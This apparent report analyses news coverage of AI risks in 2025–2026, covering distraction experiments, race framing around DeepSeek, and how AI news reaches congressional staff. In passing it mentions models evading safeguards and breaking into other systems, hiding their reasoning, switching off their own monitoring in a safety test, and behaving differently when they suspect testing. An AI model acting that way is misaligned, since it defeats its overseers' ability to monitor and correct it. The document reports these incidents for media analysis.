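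The mix of risks changed as well. AI systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight had been the leading risk in 2025. Cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. Sanchis also divided the reasons for distrust that appeared in the coverage:

| Reason for distrust in coverage, January–June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Job losses | 20% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 19% |
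| Cybercrime, hacking and fraud | 18% |
| Loss of privacy and surveillance | 15% |
| Systems beyond human oversight | 13% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% |
| Bias and discrimination | 5% |
| Easier access to biological, chemical or other dangerous materials | 1% |

Anthropic assesses its new models for the risk in the last row, and 22 per cent of the 6,300 people in CARMA's 19-country survey called it serious. Respondents could choose several risks, so that figure is not on the same scale as the 1 per cent in the table. Still, the risk ranked last of eight in the coverage but ahead of bias in the survey.

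"Beyond human oversight" is the closest of these categories to alignment, but it could also cover a welfare office that lets software reject claims without a human check. CARMA also tracked "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control" as separate narratives. Neither was among its top four for early 2026, which were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race.

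Some of the change since 2025 may be due to new countries in the analysis. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, the earlier analysis covered 12,000 articles from 37 markets. The 2026 analysis covers 45 markets. The war between the United States and Iran also increased coverage of military AI, regardless of what was happening inside the AI companies.

The bigger limitation of CARMA's count is that it stops in June, before news of the Hugging Face breach, the later incidents involving Anthropic, Meta and Google models, and Coxon's resignation. No published count seems to cover the months since. Alignment stories almost certainly became more common, given the number of incidents and the official reaction, but it is unknown by how much or whether they took space from other risks. Booth (2026) wrote in *Time* that reports of AI incidents had risen 50 per cent year over year,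 but all the categories could have grown together without any change in the mix. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which groups harms into 14 themes, finds that the mix does shift, with some themes gaining share, some coming and going, and others declining.

Old categories might also hide the change. Suppose a researcher gave GPT-4o the sentence "An experimental model evaded its safeguards and broke into another company's systems" and asked for one label from the 27-country list. "Criminal activities", which covers cyberattacks, would be a reasonable choice. A year of alignment failures could then be recorded as cybercrime.

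Environmental coverage has probably changed the most since the original counts. Fortune (2026) notes that hardly anyone tracked public opposition to data centres in May 2024, but that by February 2026 this opposition had reached an inflection point. The 1.86 per cent figure from the 27-country study covers a period before most of that debate.

### The complaint that alignment is neglected

People who think the press neglects alignment can cite the 2.8 per cent figure and how seriously some experts take the subject. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. In May 2023, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear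 war.

Earlier warnings also had less effect than Coxon's. According to Fortune, AI mainly inspired astonishment when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, much of the public still saw the company's troubles as internal corporate drama. On this account, how people receive a warning depends heavily on what else they already dislike about AI.

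No one has shown what share of AI coverage existential risk should get. A 5 per cent chance of extinction doesn't imply that 5 per cent of articles should be about it, or 50 per cent. In the 27-country study, existential risk received nearly as much coverage as the whole category that includes AI-generated child abuse images, which were already hurting people. The better argument that the news neglects existential risk is about the content of the coverage rather than the amount. A reader can see the word "extinction" many times without learning how developers test for misalignment or why those tests might fail.

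More coverage of extinction may not produce the concern that advocates of such coverage want. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. They wrote this ten months before Coxon's posts spread widely, but one week of attention from a large audience does not amount to sustained mobilization.

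### The complaint that doom is over-reported

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about what she calls the "AI panic", thinks the press gives extinction far too much attention. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes this case with two studies from 2023. A Columbia University study found extreme utopian and dystopian depictions of generative AI. A study by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins found that British headlines were often sensationalized and tended to stress warnings. The article also quotes Diakopoulos, who complained of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI".

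Two years later, Diakopoulos co-authored the counts in which existential risk appeared in a small minority of articles. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press is more concerned with tangible harms than with what public figures say about superintelligence. Vicsek and colleagues similarly found that three American newspapers emphasized everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures, although their sample ends before ChatGPT's release.

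These findings conflict less than they seem to. Roe and Perkins studied headlines from early 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The later counts cover full articles over 34 months, so a few very alarming months would barely change the average. Many people also read only headlines, and a sensational headline on a measured article that discussed only jobs would support Weiss-Blatt's complaint without adding to the count of articles about existential risk. A count of topics also can't show whether the 1,181 articles about existential risk were sober or hysterical.

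The evidence suggests that doom did not dominate AI news, at least up to 2024. It does not show whether journalists exaggerate when they do write about doom.

Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, accuses a documentary of treating two sides as equally credible by placing Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. False balance is a real failing when nearly all experts agree, as they do that human activity is warming the climate. The charge is harder to sustain here because the experts are divided. Hinton has scientific credentials comparable to Li's, and Hubinger leads alignment science at a company that builds the models. Weiss-Blatt's description of Yudkowsky also omits his decades of writing about AI risk.

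She could reply that credentials don't make an argument sound. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) takes that approach, examining each link in the argument that an intelligence explosion will create a superintelligence and that it will be lethally misaligned. If one link is very weak, even a modest amount of coverage may be too much. The incidents of 2026 show that models can get around restrictions in ways their developers did not intend, which makes misalignment harder to dismiss as speculation, but they don't show that it would be lethal.

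### The complaint that doom hides present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, objects to stories of both salvation and catastrophe. According to *Warnings Ignored*, she argues that describing AI as an autonomous superintelligence lets the people who design, fund and profit from it escape blame. Both kinds of story also work as marketing and distract from biased data, copyright infringement, exploited workers and environmental costs. KQED reports that the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly see AI's boosters and doomers as two sides of the same coin.

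*VET* (Morris, 2026) classifies claims about AI by whether they present it as good or bad, how effective they take it to be, and how they expect it to develop. Hype and doom disagree about whether AI is good or bad, but both treat it as enormously powerful. An article that condemns a company's product can therefore still flatter the company's engineers by presenting the product as powerful.

The complaint about blame applies to some existential stories, such as an article in which "AI" simply decides to wipe out humanity, but not to Coxon's warning, which blamed two companies by name.

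Others make the narrower claim that existential risk takes attention from current problems. *Big bang, low bar*, which answers these critics, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The usual answer is that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves some attention now, and that people can take it seriously without ignoring bias or fraud.

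The 27-country study includes about 1,181 articles on existential risk and about 2,120 on discrimination and bias. If editors had replaced every existential story with one about discrimination, coverage of discrimination would have grown by 56 per cent, which would matter to people who work on algorithmic bias. But this is an upper limit on the space existential stories could have taken from discrimination, since some articles discuss both subjects and editors might well have run stories unrelated to AI risk instead.

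### Testing whether doom distracts

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each person took part in only one experiment. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

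Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. The headlines were about existential threats for one group, immediate harms for another, and AI's benefits for the third. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

In the first experiment, participants then rated whether AI would cause or be capable of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions.

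The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows the effects on those ratings, with p-values adjusted for testing many hypotheses at once.

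| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

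Only one of the seven effects is negative. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The one clearly significant effect is positive, meaning that doom headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, including the one that had just read about extinction, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

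This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or fraud. It is weaker evidence about months of repeated coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. The control group read nothing, so the experiment also didn't measure what happens when a story about extinction takes space in a newspaper from other stories.

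A more important difference between officials and survey respondents is that officials have limited time to act on risks. A respondent can rate extinction and job losses 9 out of 10 each, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them, and its staff can't draft every bill at once. An official could therefore become more worried about both risks and still neglect one of them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two experiments to rank risks, which is closer to setting an agenda, but their main conclusion relies on ratings, and participants didn't have to give up work on one risk to rank another higher.

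Five headlines might also have less effect on a Senate aide who has already read the system card, or more if constituents start calling about them. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. To find out whether one displaces the other in a legislature, researchers would have to record what officials stopped working on when they took up existential risk.

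## How the race between companies and countries is reported

Officials also worry that someone else will build the most capable AI first, and this worry competes with existential risk and immediate harms for their time. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and one between the United States and China. News stories often treat these as a single race, but the two push officials towards different decisions.

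News about the company race ranks developers, measures the gap between them and tracks how quickly it is closing. Launch-day benchmark tables supply much of the material. A few people also get most of the attention. Sam Altman and Elon Musk together received 60 per cent of the 2025 coverage of AI leaders that CARMA analysed, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, received 4 per cent. News about the race tends to leave out risks that the companies share. If two developers' models both hide their reasoning, an official can learn from a ranking which does it less, but not whether either should be on sale.

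News about the AI race between countries ranks them, often by how many months one is behind or how many advanced chips it has. It tends to leave out risks that worry both the American and Chinese governments. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents and identifies areas of strong or moderate agreement about AI's risks and how to govern them.

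Slowing down is hard to discuss whether the race is between companies or countries, because a story about a race presents a competitor that slows down as losing. Yet *Method, Mind, and Morality* places the choice between slowing and speeding up development within one of the three main debates through which people make sense of AI.

Some critics doubt that the national race exists as American readers usually hear it described. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race began as a fiction and in important ways still is one, because China does not describe its own AI development as a race and the companies racing towards human-level AI are mostly American. On this view, describing the race as one between countries lets companies present a commercial rivalry as a matter of national security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports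 that most scholars reject "arms race" as a description of AI as a whole, because the technology has so many uses, but accept that there could be an arms race in its military applications.

### How common the race frame is

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, made two early counts of this kind of coverage. For *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for descriptions of AI as a race between companies, governments or others. The number of articles with this "competition" frame grew between 2012 and 2019, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the frame to explain the state of the world. Others used it to argue for change, and the Americans most often associated with that use came from the technology industry, the Senate and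 the Department of Defense.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 125,567 AI articles from a much wider range of American sources. It compared the competition frame with three others: autonomous weapons ("Killer Robots"), AI that replaces human labour ("World Without Work") and AI that creates enormous wealth ("Economic Gold Rush").

| Frame | Uses, 2012–20 | Uses, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 |
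|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

In 2020, the competition frame appeared about as often as the other three frames combined, but in only about one in 77 AI articles. Most of the remaining articles had no identifiable frame, and many simply reported what AI companies were doing.

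The search was crude because it looked for words such as "rivalry", "battle" or "arms race" within 20 characters, or about three or four words, of a mention of AI. It could miss a long feature on American fears of China and count a notice about a school's AI competition.

Much of the material also consisted of press releases, which companies and other organizations write themselves. Three distributors, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame, or 30 per cent. *The New York Times* supplied 105. Some of the releases probably concerned ordinary competition for customers. The count also combines the race between companies with the race between countries, so it can't show how often reporters wrote about China.

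No content analysis from 2025 or 2026 seems to separate coverage of the race between companies from coverage of the race between countries, and the nearest evidence is mixed. CARMA listed the arms race among the four leading narratives of early 2026. But *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy. Piper and Pearman found that "competitiveness" was less prominent among the lessons of North American stories than among those of stories from China, India and the Middle East. North American coverage could still have a strong race frame, because the lesson of a story about China catching up might be caution instead. Their sample also ends in September 2024, four months before the biggest race story of the period.

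### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, according to Bernama's *Trump Says Chinese AI App DeepSeek Should Be 'A Wakeup Call'* (2025). R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and anyone could download it. News reports said that it had cost less than $6 million to train. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, noted that this figure left out the research and experiments that came first. (The figure was actually for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1.)

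Coverage peaked almost a week after the release. Parkin (2025), in *Media Insights*, counted about 70,000 mentions worldwide, more than 63,000 of them on 26 January. That concentration is suspicious because 26 January was a Sunday, and American technology shares lost more than $1 trillion the next day. Parkin, who leads media analysis at a public relations company, also reports that OpenAI's share price fell, although OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. The count is best read as a rough indication of the amount of coverage.

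The two races merged in coverage of DeepSeek. OpenAI appeared in 35 per cent of the stories that Parkin's team studied, and the American chipmaker Nvidia in 25 per cent. One release could show both that a little-known company had caught up with OpenAI and that China had caught up with the United States. American outlets often treated this as a threat, while Chinese outlets celebrated it as a national achievement.

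The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, alarm in the United States led the federal government to create NASA and spend more on science education. The comparison therefore implies that the remedy is to spend more and move faster. It was also already familiar, since CSET had included "Sputnik Moment" in its definition of the competition frame five years earlier. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* warns that such analogies can hide complexities and raise fears beyond what the evidence supports. This one hid an important difference, which is that American companies could download R1 and build on it, as they could not with Sputnik.

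Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for *Rest of World*, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that coverage also omitted how DeepSeek's researchers were discussing technical problems with American researchers on X and seemed to regard R1 as a scientific advance they wanted to share. She said many Chinese technology companies would like to escape the contest between the US and Chinese governments.

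American readers see little of this partly because it is hard to report. Foreign outlets struggle to get journalist visas for China, and Chinese executives avoid English-language reporters because they fear that anything they say will become part of a story about US–China rivalry. American investors and officials are then left to explain what a Chinese model means, which makes stories about rivalry more likely.

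### What officials said and did

On 27 January Trump told House Republicans that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also called it potentially "very much a positive development", because companies might be able to spend less. The Hill's headline, *Trump: DeepSeek 'wake-up call' for US tech giants*, included only the first remark.

Congress responded quickly:

- **30 January.** The leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the national security adviser to consider restricting exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and barring most federal purchases of AI systems based on Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025).
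- **3 February.** Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, urged the Commerce Department to update and enforce export controls, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). Hawley had also introduced a bill to restrict the flow of AI technology between the two countries.
- **7 February.** Elkind and Phillips (2025), in *Top Republican moves to restrict AI exports amid concerns over Chinese tech*, reported that Representative Mark Green was proposing export safeguards to prevent "future shocks" like DeepSeek.
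- **8 April.** A House subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Witnesses warned against dismissing Chinese progress as imitation, according to Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025).

Much of the policy was older than the coverage. The Biden administration had introduced controls on advanced chips and tightened them shortly before leaving office. By the time coverage peaked, Trump had revoked Biden's AI safety rules and announced Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion plan for data centres. On 20 January, the day R1 was released, he had also ordered a review of export controls, according to the committee's letter. The letter asked for that review to include the H20, and said that DeepSeek demonstrated what the committee had "long argued".

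DeepSeek gave officials more specific targets. In early April the Commerce Department reportedly began requiring licences to export certain Nvidia chips to China, the first such controls of Trump's second term, according to a later client note from the law firm Mintz (2025). In June lawmakers introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. "We are in a new Cold War," said John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday.

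The effect of the news coverage is harder to judge. The fall in share prices was a focusing event (a sudden, visible event that draws press and official attention to a problem at the same time), and intelligence agencies would presumably have told senior officials about R1 even without the coverage. Coverage probably affected how many lawmakers acted and how quickly, since reporters were almost certain to be interested in a statement about DeepSeek that week.

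Officials who agreed that America had to win used R1 to support very different policies. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said R1 vindicated the decision to revoke Biden's safety rules, which Sacks thought had held back American companies while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Some people saw R1 as proof that export controls had failed, while Moolenaar's committee saw it as a reason to tighten them. Mintz (2025) observed in January that some leading American AI companies had begun to support tighter controls, which would also hold back their Chinese competitors.

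### Indexing

Reporters tend to match the range of views in their stories to the range among officials, which helps to explain why the argument over DeepSeek was so narrow. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett, who proposed this theory, called indexing, in 1990, argued that when leading officials disagree about a policy, reporters quote both sides and give critics outside government more space than they get when officials agree, however good the critics' arguments are. His main example was *The New York Times*'s coverage of American funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, which included fewer opposing views after opposition in Congress collapsed.

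Reporters need sources whose importance they can defend to an editor, and it is easier to defend quoting a senator who can vote on an issue than a professor who objects to it. Indexing can therefore happen without censorship or laziness.

Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) fits the theory well. It reports a real dispute among people who share a goal. The senators disagree about whether DeepSeek's claims are true and whether open-source models are dangerous. The proposed remedies are tighter export controls, more federal research money and lighter regulation. Nobody suggests talking to China about safety or developing AI more slowly.

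General coverage of China has moved in the direction Bennett would expect. *Ten years of transformation* (2025) compares American news reports from Xi Jinping's visits in 2013 and 2023. US foreign policy increasingly shaped the coverage, particularly as Republican and Democratic views of China converged. But two visits are a small sample, and China's own conduct also changed over the decade.

Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 is harder to explain with indexing, because it spread widely on X before any senator endorsed it. The theory better explains the following week's coverage, because once Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause development, reporters could write about a pause as a proposal in Congress.

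### Did officials get the frame from the press?

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provides the best evidence on the government's own priorities before ChatGPT. Schiff coded 63 federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in all, for three frames: innovation, ethics and geopolitics. Most of the documents came from executive agencies.

| Frame | Documents that mention it | Documents in which it dominates |
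|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Agencies mentioned ethics almost as often as innovation, but often in introductions and mission statements, and they said less about it when discussing specific policies. They also tended to treat ethics as a means to other ends. In several documents, for example, they valued public trust because it would encourage people to adopt AI. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment (making AI systems act on human values) together made up only about 16 per cent of the policy problems that Schiff counted. Schiff concludes that the government had layered ethics on top of a traditional policy of promoting innovation.

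Officials do not seem to have taken their priorities from the news. In those years the press reported on biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars, but only ten of the documents mentioned even one protest, scandal or disaster. About 96 per cent of the events mentioned in the documents were of traditional kinds, such as technical advances and military or geopolitical developments.

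The comparison with CSET's count supports the same conclusion. Geopolitics appeared in 59 per cent of the federal documents, while Imbrie and colleagues found the competition frame in 1.3 per cent of the AI articles published in 2020. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the documents average more than 36 pages and Schiff read them instead of searching for words that appear near each other. Still, it is hard to argue that officials learned to think about rival countries from news that seldom mentioned them.

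There is also some direct evidence that officials gave the frame to reporters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios column reporting that senior Biden officials talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs in public, but that every background conversation with them came back to China and the need to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

The evidence favours officials as the source, but not decisively. Schiff coded the documents alone, with no second coder to check the judgements. Schiff also acknowledges that scandals may have influenced legislators or the public without appearing in agency reports. Testing who moved first requires time series, which *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) also used. Both groups may also have taken the race frame from a third, such as technology companies. These companies were prominent among those using the frame to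 argue for change in CSET's first study, and much of the race framing in the second appeared in organizations' own press releases.

### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies warned that competitors were cheating in the AI race, whereas Coxon blamed the race itself for the danger.

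Parkin had found speculation in January 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, so the press was discussing the idea about twenty months before the agencies published their advisory. Reporters did not necessarily put it on the government's agenda, since American developers can see who uses their models heavily and had good reason to complain to officials directly.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) gave context for the accusation as well as reporting it. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. One unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. This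 disagreement matters for policy because restricting access to American models should widen the gap again if distillation explains most of the progress, but could take a lot of effort for little gain if it explains only a small part.

Reporters who cover the dispute as theft can easily miss the safety question it also raises. A company that distils a model's abilities may not reproduce its safeguards, so officials in both countries have reason to ask how the copies behave.

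### Whether the frame weakens safety policy

Defenders of race coverage can point out that the contest has real consequences. Companies do race each other, and employees such as Coxon describe that pressure as a cause of risk. Military uses of AI could affect the balance of power. If reporters avoided the subject for fear of encouraging a race, a legislator voting on chip exports would have to depend on lobbyists to learn how far behind Chinese developers are.

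*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians and companies use the race frame to make regulation look like a handicap, which it calls a "Regulation Sacrifice". Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America should "outrace" its rivals "in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The paper argues that such rhetoric limits regulation at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. In 2020, CSET warned that governments might neglect safety if they believed they were in an arms race. Imbrie and colleagues added that if the press united around framing AI as a competition, it could undermine cooperation on testing.

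Cruz's remark shows that the frame is useful to opponents of regulation, but it does not show that the frame caused their opposition. A senator who already dislikes regulation would probably find another argument if China disappeared from the news. The frame also strengthens the case for some kinds of regulation, since lawmakers justify strict export controls by the need to stay ahead. Officials who use the frame can still take up safety. Hawley, who introduced the bill to separate American and Chinese AI in early 2025, opened an investigation of OpenAI's security breach in September 2026.

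A simple model helps show when reporting on a race could make it more dangerous. Suppose a government and its rival can each choose to be careful or to race. The numbers are invented, and each shows how good the outcome is for the government.

| Government's choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Being careful is the better choice when *q* is above two-thirds. News that lowers an official's estimate of *q* from 0.75 to 0.6 would therefore change the decision from being careful to racing, even if the rival's plans had not changed.

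If racing against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains a lasting advantage, then racing is better whatever the rival does, and news about the rival's intentions doesn't change that. People who see the contest this way have little reason to worry about news that frames it as a race, while those who think both sides would prefer to be careful have strong reason to.

In the first case, an official needs accurate evidence about how careful the rival is likely to be. Benchmark scores and chip counts show how fast China could develop AI, but they are weak evidence of whether it wants to race. The safety regulations that Sacks overlooked were better evidence of that, and a story about DeepSeek could have covered them in a sentence, as Meyer's did.

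## How AI news reaches officials and their staff

A story that mentions China's safety rules can inform a legislator's vote on chip exports only if it reaches the legislator's office, where staff do much of the reading. If a newspaper reports that a model switched off its own monitoring in a safety test, a Senate aide might see the story in a morning newsletter, and a press assistant might add it to the clips, a daily bundle of articles for the office. The aide might then ask a chatbot for a summary and a list of similar incidents, turn the answer into a one-page memo, and draft a question for an AI executive testifying the following week.

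This aide is imaginary, but there is good evidence for some of the steps. Surveys show that people who work on policy in Washington read newsletters. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, who described using chatbots for research, speeches, amendments and hearings. One Republican aide said a subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses and help write questions for them. Hearings also leave public transcripts.

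The clips and the memo are harder to study because offices rarely publish them. A researcher who finds a question about monitoring in a transcript can't tell whether the aide got it from the newspaper, a lobbyist or an expert who had worried about the problem for years. No published study seems to have followed an AI story through every step. Errors are hard to trace for the same reason. Between Hubinger's post and Hawley's letter, one person's estimate of the risk of extinction was misattributed to three researchers. The mistake could have been made in a news summary, a memo or the final draft.

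### Surveys of what Washington reads

Public affairs firms, which advise clients on how to influence officials, ran the main recent surveys. Avoq (2024) and Avoq (2026) announced results from one firm's annual survey. Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* reports on a newer survey called We Ask DC, and Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* covers one by Penta Group.

| Survey | Respondents | Who they were | Run by |
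|---|---|---|---|
| Avoq, 2024 | More than 200 | Policy insiders from both parties and various industries | Avoq |
| Avoq, 2026 | Not stated in the announcement | Policy insiders on a standing panel | Avoq and Quadrant Strategies |
| We Ask DC, 2026 | 400 | Policymakers, political professionals, advocates and issue experts | DCI and Victory Phones |
| Penta, 2026 | 2,060 | Policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies | Penta Group |

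In Avoq's 2024 survey, 65 per cent of respondents said they read email newsletters every day, down from about 75 per cent a year earlier. Politico Playbook was the favourite in both parties, according to PR Daily's *By the Numbers*. Among the general public, newsletters remain a niche source of news, and most people who get news from them leave most of the issues they receive unread, according to Pew Research Center's *Email newsletters as a source of news*. Some of the daily readers in Avoq's survey may also leave most of their newsletters unread.

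Avoq also asked what influences policy decisions, and 59 per cent of respondents said national journalists were a very big or somewhat big influence, compared with 62 per cent for other policy influencers and 58 per cent for Google search. Even a perfectly random sample of 200 would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the differences between the three are too small to rank them. The figures are also respondents' opinions about influence, and a lobbyist who pitches stories to reporters may well overrate the effect of those stories.

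By 2026 Avoq was reporting supporters of Trump's MAGA movement separately from other Republicans. Democrats relied most on news sites, other Republicans on newsletters, and MAGA insiders on X and search. The most-followed opinion leaders were Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, among Democrats, Jake Sherman of Punchbowl News among other Republicans, and Elon Musk among MAGA insiders. An AI story is therefore likely to reach a Republican aide who follows Sherman as news about a bill or a dispute in Congress. A MAGA aide may get it from Musk, who owns X and has a commercial interest in AI.

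We Ask DC reports a larger role for social media and podcasts. In that survey, 53 per cent of respondents said social media had overtaken traditional media in shaping politics and policy, although only 9 per cent trusted it most. Half said podcasts were at least as influential as traditional media, and 36 per cent named them as their main source of information while commuting. This makes it plausible that shows such as *All-In* have listeners in government, but respondents could equally have meant other podcasts, such as *The Daily*.

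Both surveys use the word "insider" to cover lobbyists and advocates as well as officials, which can make their results misleading about officials. Suppose 70 per cent of a sample are lobbyists, and 75 per cent of them read newsletters every day, compared with 40 per cent of the officials. The overall figure would be 64.5 per cent, almost exactly Avoq's figure but far above the figure for officials. For Punchbowl News and LSG's *The Canvass 2025* (2025), LSG surveyed senior congressional staff separately from lobbyists and other advocates, polling the staff five times during the year. Penta's sample is the best of the four for studying decision-makers, since it consists of policymakers and senior staff.

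None of these surveys separates AI news from other news. An aide can read Playbook every morning for a year and see little about alignment. Researchers would learn more by asking officials which AI risk they last read about, where they read about it, and whether they did anything as a result.

### Chatbots as a news channel

In Penta's survey, 27 per cent of respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. About six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research (42 per cent) or for writing and editing statements, memos and reports (40 per cent). Avoq's higher figure of 96 per cent covers insiders who use AI tools "personally or professionally", so it includes people who use them only occasionally or outside work. It does not measure daily use, though the announcement presents it as a sign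 of how quickly AI has become part of policymakers' daily lives.

In Penta's survey, 69 per cent of Republicans used AI daily, compared with 57 per cent of Democrats. Penta gave the results exclusively to Axios.

Both chambers of Congress allow staff to use several chatbots for official work. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and The Washington Post reports that about half are in use. House guidance forbids staff to give a chatbot constituents' information or let it finalize legislation, but most of the staff the Post's reporters interviewed did not know the rules. In the summer of 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of a defence bill, including the time stamp and the words "Claude responded".

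People can use a chatbot without trusting it much. Only 4 per cent of We Ask DC's respondents had high confidence in the accuracy of AI-generated news and policy information. Senator Tommy Tuberville, who talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives across Alabama, told the *Post* that chatbots may be wrong but "they put you on the right path". The subjects a chatbot's answer covers matter for agenda-setting, because someone who checks every fact in the answer may still never look for a subject it left out.

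A newsletter's editor chooses which stories an aide sees, whereas a chatbot usually answers the question the aide types. An aide who has never heard that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested is unlikely to ask about it. The wording of a question also does much to frame the answer. "Would this bill help China catch up?" invites an answer about a race, while "What could go wrong with this model?" invites one about risk. If staff replaced newsletters with chatbots, editors might have less influence on which AI risks staff think about, and the companies that make the chatbots would have more influence on how staff understand the risks they ask about.

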